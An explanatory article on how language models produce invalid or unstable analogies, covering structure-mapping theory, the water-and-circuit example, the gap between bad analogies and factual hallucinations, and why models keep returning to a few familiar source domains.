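# Invalid and unstable analogies from language models: how they arise and how to detect them

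## What an analogy claims, and what makes it far

An analogy compares two things by how the parts within each relate to each other, whether or not the things look alike. Large language models can draw one between almost any two fields on request. A teacher can ask for inflation to be explained through the spread of a disease, and an engineer can ask for a cooling method based on termite mounds. Some of the resulting comparisons fail even though they read as well as the ones that hold up. An analogy is invalid when its correspondences do not support the conclusion someone draws from it or the use someone makes of it. It is unstable when repeating the request, or rewording it without changing its meaning, produces a different comparison or conclusion.

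Most of the methods for analyzing analogies come from psychologists and philosophers who were writing about people rather than machines.

### The parts of an analogy

Schoolbooks often explain electricity by comparing a circuit to plumbing. The circuit is the target, meaning the thing that somebody wants to explain, design or decide about. The plumbing is the source, the field that supplies the comparison (psychologists often call it the "base"). The mapping is the list of which element of the source corresponds to which element of the target. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, a study of how novices reason about circuits, set out the mapping roughly like this:

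| Water system (source) | Electric circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| water | electric charge |
| pipe | wire |
| pump, or raised reservoir | battery |
| narrow section of pipe | resistor |
| pressure | voltage |
| flow rate | current |
| narrowness | resistance |
| flow rises with pressure | current rises with voltage |
| flow falls as the pipe narrows | current falls as resistance rises |

The last two rows matter most, because they let a learner who understands tanks but has never seen a circuit diagram correctly predict how batteries behave. An analogical inference is a new claim about the target, derived from the source through the mapping. If one reservoir is stacked on top of another, the water stands twice as high, so the pressure at the outlet doubles and the flow doubles with it. By the mapping, two batteries connected end to end should drive twice the current through the same resistor,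 and they do. If the reservoirs are side by side, the height stays the same, so the flow does not change, though the supply lasts longer. The same is true of two batteries side by side.

A disanalogy is a difference that blocks an inference. For example, water pours out of a cut pipe, but current stops when a wire is cut, so the same mapping leads to a wrong inference here. The water escapes because the cut opens a way through the walls that held it in. Cutting a wire is closer to plugging the pipe, because it puts air into the current's only path, and household voltages can't push a current through air.

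A reader needs knowledge of circuits to tell which of the two inferences is false, because the wording doesn't show it. Both begin with a true statement about water and use the correspondences in the table.

### Structure-mapping

Most later work on analogy builds on the account that the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She began by objecting to the idea that an analogy is better the more features its two sides share. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something else. Whether both are cylindrical doesn't affect how good the analogy is.

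Her theory turns this into rules about the form of statements. An attribute describes one object, as in WET(water). A relation connects two or more, as in FLOWS-THROUGH(water, pipe). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, and the most important example is CAUSE. Suppose that the source objects $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ correspond to the target objects $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ Then:

- attributes stay behind: $A(b_i)$ gives no reason to expect $A(t_i)$;
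- relations carry over: $R(b_i, b_j) \rightarrow R(t_i, t_j)$;
- connected systems of relations carry over first: $R'(R_1(b_i,b_j), R_2(b_k,b_l)) \rightarrow R'(R_1(t_i,t_j), R_2(t_k,t_l))$.

Gentner named the last rule the systematicity principle. Pressure, narrowness and flow rate form a connected system because changing one changes at least one of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* states both laws. For an ideal fluid, pressure difference equals flow rate times a constant ($\Delta p = \dot{V}k$), and for a wire, voltage difference equals current times resistance ($\Delta v = iR$). "The water is colder than the pipe" is also a relation, and may well be true, but it isn't connected to the other relations, so no listener would carry it over to the circuit.

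Two further constraints keep a mapping consistent. Gentner and Markman (1997) state them outright, where the 1983 paper touches on the first only in a footnote. Each element may have at most one counterpart. The table above offers two candidates for the battery, a pump and a reservoir, and these belong to two versions of the analogy. An explanation in which the battery is a reservoir when it runs flat, and a pump when the current comes back round to it, has quietly used both. The other constraint is that matched relations must have matched arguments, which Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write as

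$$\text{Map}(R(x_1,x_2)) = R'(y_1,y_2) \Rightarrow \text{Map}(x_1)=y_1 \wedge \text{Map}(x_2)=y_2$$

If "pressure drives water through the narrow section" matches "voltage drives charge through the resistor", then the narrow section must correspond to the resistor for the rest of the comparison and cannot later correspond to the switch.

These rules are exact enough for software to apply, but they test only form. Gentner intended this. The rules depend on how a person's knowledge is structured, whatever its subject, and she treats the truth of the resulting claims as "a separate matter". She illustrates systematicity with the comparison "heat is like water", applied to heat escaping from a warm house in winter. A hearer might know that a vessel of water has a lid on top, and also that a puncture in the vessel causes the water to flow out. The theory favours the second piece of knowledge because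 it is a causal chain, and it is also the useful one for understanding the house. But when the comparison is between a cut pipe and a cut wire, the same preference leads to the false inference that the wire leaks current. Gentner and Markman accept that such inferences "are only guesses", and that any process that can produce new true inferences can also produce false ones.

A false conclusion can also come from misunderstanding the source. Two resistors in parallel let more current through than one, because the charge has two paths. Water in two narrow pipes behaves the same way, so the analogy is sound here, but many learners reason that two obstacles must slow the flow more than one. Gentner and Gentner expected that a different source, a crowd pushing through gates, would make the right answer easier to see. Of the 36 students they tested, seven consistently thought of electricity as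 a flowing fluid and understood how water behaves, while eight consistently thought of it as moving objects, as in a crowd. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries and the crowd group on resistors, but the groups were tiny and the result was right at the usual threshold for significance.

They then taught each of 18 people one of three models. In 93% of their answers, people in the crowd group judged that two parallel resistors would carry at least as much current as one, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. The group that learned the reservoir model should have done especially well on batteries but did not. Its members answered only 35% of the questions about the water's flow rate correctly, and a correct mapping is little help to someone who misunderstands the source.

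### Positive, negative and neutral analogy

Structure-mapping describes which statements carry over from source to target. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a 1966 book on models in science, focused more on how much is known about those statements beforehand. She listed source and target in two columns and sorted the entries into positive, negative and neutral analogies, terms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1921. The positive analogy contains the known likenesses, such as flow rising with pressure. The negative analogy contains the known differences, such as water being wet and leaking. The neutral analogy contains statements that are true of the source but that nobody has yet checked in the target.

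New ideas can only come from the neutral part of an analogy, and so do an honest reasoner's mistakes. What counts as neutral also depends on what the reasoner knows. An electrician knows that a cut wire doesn't leak current the way a cut pipe leaks water, so the leak belongs to the negative analogy and doesn't mislead them. For a beginner, the leak is neutral and looks as promising as the stacked reservoirs.

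Hesse added conditions for a good analogical argument. The feature carried over must be causally linked, in the source, to the features that the two sides share, and the negative analogy must not include any essential property of the source. The causal condition is probably too strict, because it would rule out analogies in mathematics. But it is right to require relevance, since even many similarities give little support to a conclusion if none of them is related to it.

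### What makes a source far

A far-domain analogy joins fields with little shared subject matter or vocabulary. Plumbing and electricity are not very distant, at least in their language, since both use words like "current" and "flow". In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produce far-domain analogies for research problems. In one of them, the target was an implant that releases a cancer drug and the source was environmental engineering. The implant corresponded to a leaking underground storage tank, the drug to the contaminant, and healthy tissue to protected water resources. In both cases, a substance is released from a fixed location, spreads through an uneven medium and forms a concentration gradient. The candidate solution was a groundwater simulator, which is made to predict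 where pollution goes.

There are two common ways to put a number on distance. One uses text embeddings. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content end up pointing in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$ gives their similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Distance is then one minus this value. The measure is easy to compute and repeatable, but it depends heavily on topic and wording, and might well place circuits and plumbing closer together than the physics warrants. The other way is to have people or a language model rate the distance. Shen and colleagues had a model score the distance between problem and source, and checked its scores on analogy quality against human preferences. They also used cosine similarity, but only to compare the proposed solutions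 with each other. A rater can look past vocabulary but has to decide what counts as one field. For example, an engineer sees hydraulics and electronics as separate subjects, while most other people consider both to be physics.

A high distance score is not evidence that an analogy holds. Gentner sorts comparisons by how many attributes and how many relations the two sides share. The atom and the solar system are far apart, and their comparison is an analogy because they share many relations but few attributes. Coffee and the solar system are also far apart, but they share almost no attributes or relations, so she calls their comparison an anomaly.

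Gentner argues that near comparisons are easy to find but teach little, because two similar things overlap in so many ways that it is hard to tell which shared feature matters. A distant pair shares little besides the relations, so the principle is easier to see. People are also bad at finding distant sources unaided. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia overview *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a new scenario. All of them had seen films with a parallel plot, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film; when it did not, 30% did. A language model can supply on demand the distant sources that people tend not to recall, and such sources tend to make the resulting ideas more original.

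### Explaining, finding ideas and arguing

How well an analogy has to fit depends on its purpose. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes three functions. A didactic analogy gives a simple image of something complicated, a heuristic one suggests a property that the target might have, and an argumentative one supports the belief that the target has that property.

An analogy used to explain something has to fit the part under discussion, and the explainer has to know where it stops fitting. HyperPhysics' *What's Wrong with the Water circuit analogy?*, a page from a university physics reference, recommends the water comparison for a quick view of simple direct-current circuits but adds that it must break down at some point. It also reports that a college teacher of motors and generators told students to avoid the analogy because it leaves out the energy of the magnetic field.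 A learner who has a fluent explanation but no such teacher cannot tell from the analogy itself where it stops fitting.

An analogy used to find ideas can fit much less closely. One relation worth trying is enough, provided that a test follows, because a bad analogy then wastes only about the effort of testing it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that points attract the fluid, and asked whether they attract lightning too. He had no causal account linking the twelve properties to attraction by points, but he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Even a failed parallel can be informative. Gentner and Markman describe how Johannes Kepler compared the sun's power to move the planets with its light, asked whether that power could undergo an eclipse, decided that it could not, and concluded that the two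 were different.

An analogy has to meet the highest standard when it is used as an argument, because it is itself the support for the conclusion, and often no test follows. Counting similarities does not help, because whether a similarity is relevant depends on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have the same logical properties, yet nobody would infer from flocks of same-coloured swans that congruent line segments come in clusters. The encyclopedia concludes that nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference.

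English courts have had to decide such questions one case at a time. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew of its defects. On the surface, a crane is much more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer, but the crane case lacked the decisive relation, which was harm from something the victim could not inspect.

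The same mapping can therefore be valid for one use and invalid for another. We can fairly use the table of water and circuit correspondences to explain why two stacked batteries double the current, but using it to argue that a cut wire drains the battery would be invalid.

### Sampling and temperature

Part of what decides which analogy a language model produces is chance. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities; the software then draws a token at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature, written $T$, is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion:

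$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has to complete "Electric current is like" and can choose only between "water", with a score of 2, and "traffic", with a score of 1. The software picks "water" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Close to zero, it picks "water" almost every time. Shen and colleagues ran all three of their models at 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged. Each later word depends on the words before it, so this one random choice can determine the source for the whole answer, along with the mapping and the inferences a reader draws.

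## How an invalid analogy differs from a factual hallucination

A language model that compares a circuit to plumbing can misdescribe either one, or describe both correctly and still compare them badly. Researchers call the factual errors hallucinations, and many tools for finding errors in a model's output look for those. These tools can miss an invalid analogy between two correctly described things.

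### What counts as a hallucination

A factual hallucination is a model's fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two ways researchers usually divide hallucinations. The older comes from tasks such as summarization, where the model works from a given text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts that text, and an extrinsic one adds something readers cannot confirm from it. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, a summary saying the company beat the forecast contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary adding that the chief executive resigned, which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one.

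The newer division is between faithfulness errors, in which the answer departs from the model's input, and factuality errors, in which it makes a false claim about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, further divides factuality errors into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document saying the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the document. Bang and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for answers that conflict with the input or the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date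 rather than hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host.

Definitions of "hallucination" vary widely. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts content that contradicts itself logically.

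Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover most of these uses with a single rule. Whoever runs the evaluation first chooses a reference for what is true, such as a document, a database or the state of a chess game. They then list the claims $C(y)$ that an answer $y$ makes, and use the reference to mark each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown. If $T(x,c)$ is the mark for claim $c$ in reply to the request $x$, the answer is a hallucination if and only if

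$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Under this rule, a single false claim makes an answer a hallucination. A claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown, and a bad plan that follows from correct beliefs is a different kind of error. An answer with no false claims is therefore never a hallucination, however badly its claims fit together.

### How true sentences make a bad comparison

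A language model might write, "A battery is like a tap. Opening a tap starts the water flowing, and connecting a battery starts the current flowing." Both halves of the second sentence are true. The first sentence maps a battery onto a tap, and that mapping is wrong because a tap only lets through water that something else is pushing, whereas a battery pushes the current itself. Someone who trusts the mapping will expect a second battery in series to add nothing, since a second tap on the same pipe adds nothing, but the second battery actually doubles the current.

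Human fact-checkers regularly deal with true statements that mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a statement that a man had a fight with his partner and decided to break up with her. Readers assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If he had decided before the fight, the statement misleads them even though both halves are true. The paper criticizes systems that translate a claim into formal logic and accept it if it follows from verified premises. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this objection as a real limit on such systems. The problem applies especially to analogies, because they place statements side by side for the reader to draw a conclusion from.

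*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured how badly automatic checkers handle stories whose events have been reordered. GPT-4o-mini broke each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, then wrote new versions with the events in a different order. In one example, a man is violent, his partner leaves him, and she later goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

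Automatic evaluators then scored the true and altered versions against the original text. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true version gets a higher score than a randomly chosen altered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FactScore, which breaks a text into small facts and checks each separately, reached 50.45%. The best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text at once, reached 64.23%. The texts were stories rather than analogies, and the evaluators were models from 2024 and 2025, some of them very small. A stronger model would surely do better when reading the whole text, but it would not help a method that checks facts one at a time, because the individual facts are the same in both versions.

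### Six errors in one comparison

The comparison between water and circuits can go wrong in at least six ways. The last column of the table is about a fact-checker that splits a text into separate claims and looks each one up.

| Error | Faulty version | Would the fact-checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False fact about the source | "The wider a water tank, the higher the pressure at its outlet, so a fat battery has a higher voltage than a thin one." | Yes. Pressure depends on the depth of the water. |
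| False fact about the target | "A sprinkler takes water out of a hose, and a bulb takes current out of a wire." | Yes. As much current leaves the bulb as enters it. |
| Wrong correspondence | "A battery is like a tap. Opening a tap starts the water flowing, and connecting a battery starts the current flowing." | Probably not. The facts about taps and batteries are true. |
| Match of surface only | "Pipes and wires are both long and thin, and both run through the walls of a house, so a circuit works like plumbing." | No. The likenesses are real. |
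| Inference past a disanalogy | "One pipe is enough to bring water to a tap, and a wire brings current to a lamp in the same way." | Only if someone writes out the conclusion that a lamp needs just one wire. |
| Too vague to be wrong | "Electricity, like water, always seeks a balance." | No. It contains nothing definite to look up. |

False facts about tanks and bulbs are the easiest errors to correct, because the right facts are in any physics textbook. Correcting the fact about the tank even repairs the analogy. A wide tank and a narrow one filled to the same depth give the same pressure, just as a fat battery and a thin one of the same type both supply 1.5 volts, though the fat one lasts longer. Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, should prevent many errors like these. Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval works well when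 the truth consists of individual facts in external documents, but does not help when the model has to infer the answer.

If a model wrongly matches the battery to a tap, retrieval could still find pages that confirm everything it wrote about taps and about batteries. Because the analogy between water and circuits is so familiar, retrieval might also find a page with the standard mapping, where the battery corresponds to a pump. There is probably no such page for a newly invented far-domain analogy, such as the drug implant and the leaking storage tank in the study by Shen and colleagues. No universal formal rule can determine whether an analogy is valid, as Bartha (2020) also accepts, so a checker needs to know which relations matter in the particular target.

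The surface match has a partly right conclusion, since a simple circuit does work like plumbing in several respects. But the length of the wires and their place in the walls are no evidence for this. A fibre-optic cable is also long and thin and runs through the walls, yet nothing like water pressure drives the light inside it. Checking that each likeness is accurate therefore doesn't test whether the likenesses support the conclusion.

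The comparison between the tap and the lamp can lead readers to conclude that a lamp needs only one wire, though the text never says so. Tap water leaves through the drain and needs no pipe back to the reservoir, but current has to return to the battery, so a lamp needs two wires. A fact-checker would catch the false claim if the text stated it. Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, so that a system can check those too, but they have not tested the idea.

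Pointing out where an analogy fails may not stop it from misleading people. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) reports this problem in medical students who had learned about blood flow by comparing it with household plumbing. The students knew that blood vessels, unlike plumbing pipes, are not rigid. In rigid pipes with steady pressure, the only substantial opposition to flow is resistance, which depends mainly on the pipe's width. In the body, the stretching of the vessels and the inertia of the blood at each heartbeat also oppose the flow. The students tended to ignore these effects or treat them as forms of resistance. For example, they thought stretchiness mattered because it changed the vessel's width. A fact-checker looking for the claim that blood vessels are rigid would have found nothing, because none of the students believed it.

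Spiro and colleagues list eight ways analogies mislead and do not consider their list complete. The table isn't complete either. The students also left the pulsing acceleration of the blood out of their account of blood pressure, because household plumbing has nothing like it. Checking their sentences one by one wouldn't reveal the omission.

A vague analogy can pass a factual check because it makes no claim that can be verified. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for scoring the factual accuracy of long texts, instructs that an empty string be returned for any sentence that cannot be verified, so the sentence is dropped before checking begins. Liu and colleagues classify a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown, and therefore not a hallucination. Definite claims are much easier to check. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data and formally verifies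 the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A check of this kind could be applied to "two batteries in line double the current", but "electricity seeks a balance" is too vague for it.

Real model output contains several of these errors. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten high-school physics and biology concepts, and judged 16 of the 30 correct. In 27% of the analogies, the everyday objects behaved in ways that break physical laws or common sense, which is roughly a false fact about the source. In 23%, the analogy did not accurately mirror the concept. One object played different roles in different places in 23%, which breaks the rule that each element has one counterpart, and one analogy contradicted itself.

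The researchers added instructions against all four errors to the prompt, but the share of correct analogies stayed at 53%. When GPT-4o then picked the best of three candidates for each concept, six of the ten were correct. All five biology analogies were sound. Of the five in physics, three were wrong, one was correct but asked students to imagine something that does not exist, and one was an example rather than an analogy. The thirty analogies contained bad correspondences as well as impossible facts, but such a small sample from one 2024 model can't show how common each error is today.

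### How the use changes the verdict

The comparison between the tap and the lamp is a bad argument for wiring a lamp with one wire, and it is worse as an explanation for a beginner, who has no reason to doubt it. The false inference might still be useful for brainstorming. An engineer who wants to save on cable could start from it, ask what else might carry the current back, and think of the ground. Some rural power lines run on a single wire and use the earth as the return path.

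According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or only that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they were inhabited. These shared features may be reason enough to investigate, but they are very weak evidence that a planet such as Mars has inhabitants, because Reid had no account of how any of them would produce life.

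Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a comparison between a restaurant kitchen and a living cell, in which cooks correspond to ribosomes (the parts of the cell that build proteins) and dishes to proteins. The analogy can help a class understand how proteins are made, but it would be a poor basis for a lesson on cell division because, as they point out, kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two.

Some errors in the table are easier to excuse than others. A surface match can serve as a memory aid, and a wrong correspondence can prompt a good idea by accident. A vague comparison is of little use even in brainstorming, because it suggests nothing to test. A false claim about water tanks is false whatever the analogy is used for, although it may do no harm if someone tests the resulting idea.

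An analogy's validity depends on what the reader uses it for, whereas a factual answer can be judged without knowing its use once someone has chosen the reference to check it against. That choice can change the verdict, so the difference between the two kinds of failure is smaller than it first appears. For example, the answer "Paris" may be right or wrong depending on whether the reference is the world or the user's document. A reader can also change an analogy's use without noticing, for instance by copying a comparison from a brainstorming session into a report, where the same words become an argument.

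### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" is arguably the wrong word for a poor comparison. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term to confident incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues want to restrict it to false claims about the reference world, and they warn against calling every wrong answer a hallucination. The comparison between the battery and the tap contains a bad mapping but no false statement about either thing. If researchers counted it together with invented court cases and wrong dates, they could tell little from a falling hallucination rate about which problem had improved.

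The terms proposed as alternatives to "hallucination" fit invalid analogies no better. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", but a bad analogy can consist entirely of true facts. Others prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory. Kim and colleagues use that term for only one type of hallucination, which they identify by asking the model the same question in about ten wordings. If the model never gives the right answer, they call the error a confabulation. If it gives the right answer to some wordings, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. This test requires a known right answer, but a request for an analogy rarely has a single right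 answer.

The argument for the wider usage is that both kinds of error affect the reader in similar ways. Kim and colleagues require confidence in their definition because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it, and the same is true of a confident comparison with a bad mapping. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find a model, similarly criticizes the usual categories for classifying the text when the harm depends on whether a reader notices the error or acts on it. By that standard, buying the wrong parts because of a bad analogy is as harmful as buying them because of a false specification. A common explanation for the model's confidence in both cases is that training rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt.

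Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) already use the term in its wider sense in *Can LLMs Recognize Their Own Analogical Hallucinations?*, applying it when a model picks an irrelevant analogy or fails to adapt a relevant one. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 solve school mathematics and programming problems by first recalling similar problems, so the analogies were close ones between exercises in the same field. They then tested how well estimates of the model's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 matches a perfect ranking. For GPT-4 on mathematics, the estimate that performed better overall scored 0.39 on the recalled problems alone and 0.20 on the full answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the uncertainty arises when the model transfers the solution. The scores more directly show that uncertainty was a poorer guide to errors after the transfer.

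The narrower usage of "hallucination" is more useful for finding and fixing errors, though the wider one describes the harm correctly. A reader can correct a hallucination about water tanks by looking up the facts, but has to examine the mapping to correct a wrong correspondence. A bad analogy that ends in an explicit false claim belongs to both categories.

### Whether detectors of false facts carry over

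Some detectors examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. An earlier study found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons (units that each compute a single number) in a language model's feed-forward layers could predict when the model would hallucinate on general-knowledge questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether such neurons also predict errors in other fields.

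They tested five small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, on six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. For each domain they sampled 1,000 questions, marked each answer as right or wrong, and measured how strongly each neuron contributed while the model processed the question. They then trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from a small number of neurons, and tested every classifier on every domain.

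Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. Since 0.5 is guessing, they lost more than three quarters of their advantage over guessing. All five models showed a clear drop. In an extreme case, a classifier trained on code questions scored 0.210 on moral judgments, so its predictions were mostly backwards. Law and science were a partial exception, as classifiers trained on one and tested on the other averaged about 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two fields share a kind of structured reasoning. The multiple-choice format of both tests might also explain some of the transfer.

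That points to a wider problem with the study, whose domains differ in task as well as subject. The finance questions asked for the sentiment of a phrase, while the code questions asked whether a program had a security flaw. The study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so part of the drop may come from the change of task. The neurons also seem to be signs of error more than causes, since switching them off barely changed how often the models were wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

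The study did not include analogies in any of its six domains, so it doesn't show how well such a detector would work on them. It only gives a reason to doubt that a detector trained on false facts would flag an invalid analogy in which a model maps a battery to a tap but gets every fact about both right.

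## Choosing a distant source: repeated domains, forced variety and the cost of distance

A user who asks a language model for an analogy "from a completely different field" leaves the choice of source to the model. Although large models are trained on text from nearly every field, in practice they keep using the same few sources. Users and researchers can push a model toward less familiar ones, but the resulting analogies tend to score lower, and it is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from the distance between source and subject.

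### The same few fields

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, the request "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. Plotted by their embeddings, the 1,250 answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Switching to another model adds little variety. Over a wider set of 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

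Asking models to draw on other fields adds little variety. Shen, Druckmann and Zou, whose analogy-based method produced the comparison between a drug implant and a leaking tank, also tried simply telling models to look for solutions in other domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together made 150 attempts at each biomedical problem and came up with only seven or eight domains. The effective number of domains, which gives less weight to rare or similar ones, was 2.84 with the instruction and 2.64 without it.

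*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) looked at analogies themselves. It tested five closed models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet, listed as version 4.6 in the main text and 4.5 in the appendix) and five small open ones (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini). Each model received a sentence from one of three datasets of short stories and metaphors and had to write an analogous sentence. The given sentence is the target and the new one supplies the source, though the paper swaps these terms. The researchers collected ten answers for every sentence and had GPT-4o-mini group them by field. When people checked a tenth of the data, they agreed with the grouping in 95% of cases.

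One version of the prompt told the models to be "as creative and diverse as possible" in choosing a domain. The paper reports that even then, ten answers covered only about two fields on average. Grok 4.5 did best, with 3.5. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the answers kept returning to books and quiet rivers. The paper's full results for the open models are a little better than its summary. With the instruction to be diverse, four of the five still covered only about three fields, and Qwen3-8B covered 2.2. The summary's figure of two is closer to their results without the instruction.

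The closed models also overlapped with each other. The researchers measured this with MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text and approaches 1 as they become indistinguishable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, though Gemini 2.5 Pro overlapped less with GPT-5.2 and Claude. MAUVE is computed on whole sentences, so shared phrasing and shared fields both raise the score.

These counts probably understate the variety of analogies the models can give in conversation. Each of the ten answers came from a separate request for one analogy, so the model had no information that it had already used a river. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared separate requests with a procedure that shows the model its earlier answers and requests a new one, using Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. Showing Qwen3-8B its earlier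 answers raised the share of distinct calculation steps from 35% to 80% with no loss of accuracy, although for Qwen3-14B accuracy dropped from 94% to 73%. A user whose first answer is the river may well get a different analogy by asking for one from another field.

### Why the familiar source wins

A model chooses a source partly at random, but training has already made some sources more likely than others. Developers first train a "base model" to predict a huge body of text, then train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the ratings themselves favour familiar answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability.

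In simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues model the reward that a rater gives to an answer $y$ as

$$R(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here $q(y)$ is how good the answer really is, $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Training then looks for the highest reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the base model. If it reaches its optimum, the trained model's probabilities $p_1$ are

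$$p_1(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma} \, e^{q(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

When several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and only the power $\gamma$ matters. Suppose a base model compares electric current to water 50% of the time, to traffic 30% and to a crowd 20%, and all three comparisons are equally good. With $\gamma = 3$, the trained model uses water 78% of the time, traffic 17% and the crowd 5%. A slight preference among raters has made a common choice the usual one, even though nobody thought the water comparison was better.

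The example answers used in training also affect variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. One branch learned from examples written by two other models, and this step alone removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. At the same stage, a branch with more mixed examples was 38% below the base model. Models that skipped the examples and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

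Even a small batch of training text can give a model a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data. The source a model uses most often for analogies could also come from a small part of its training data.

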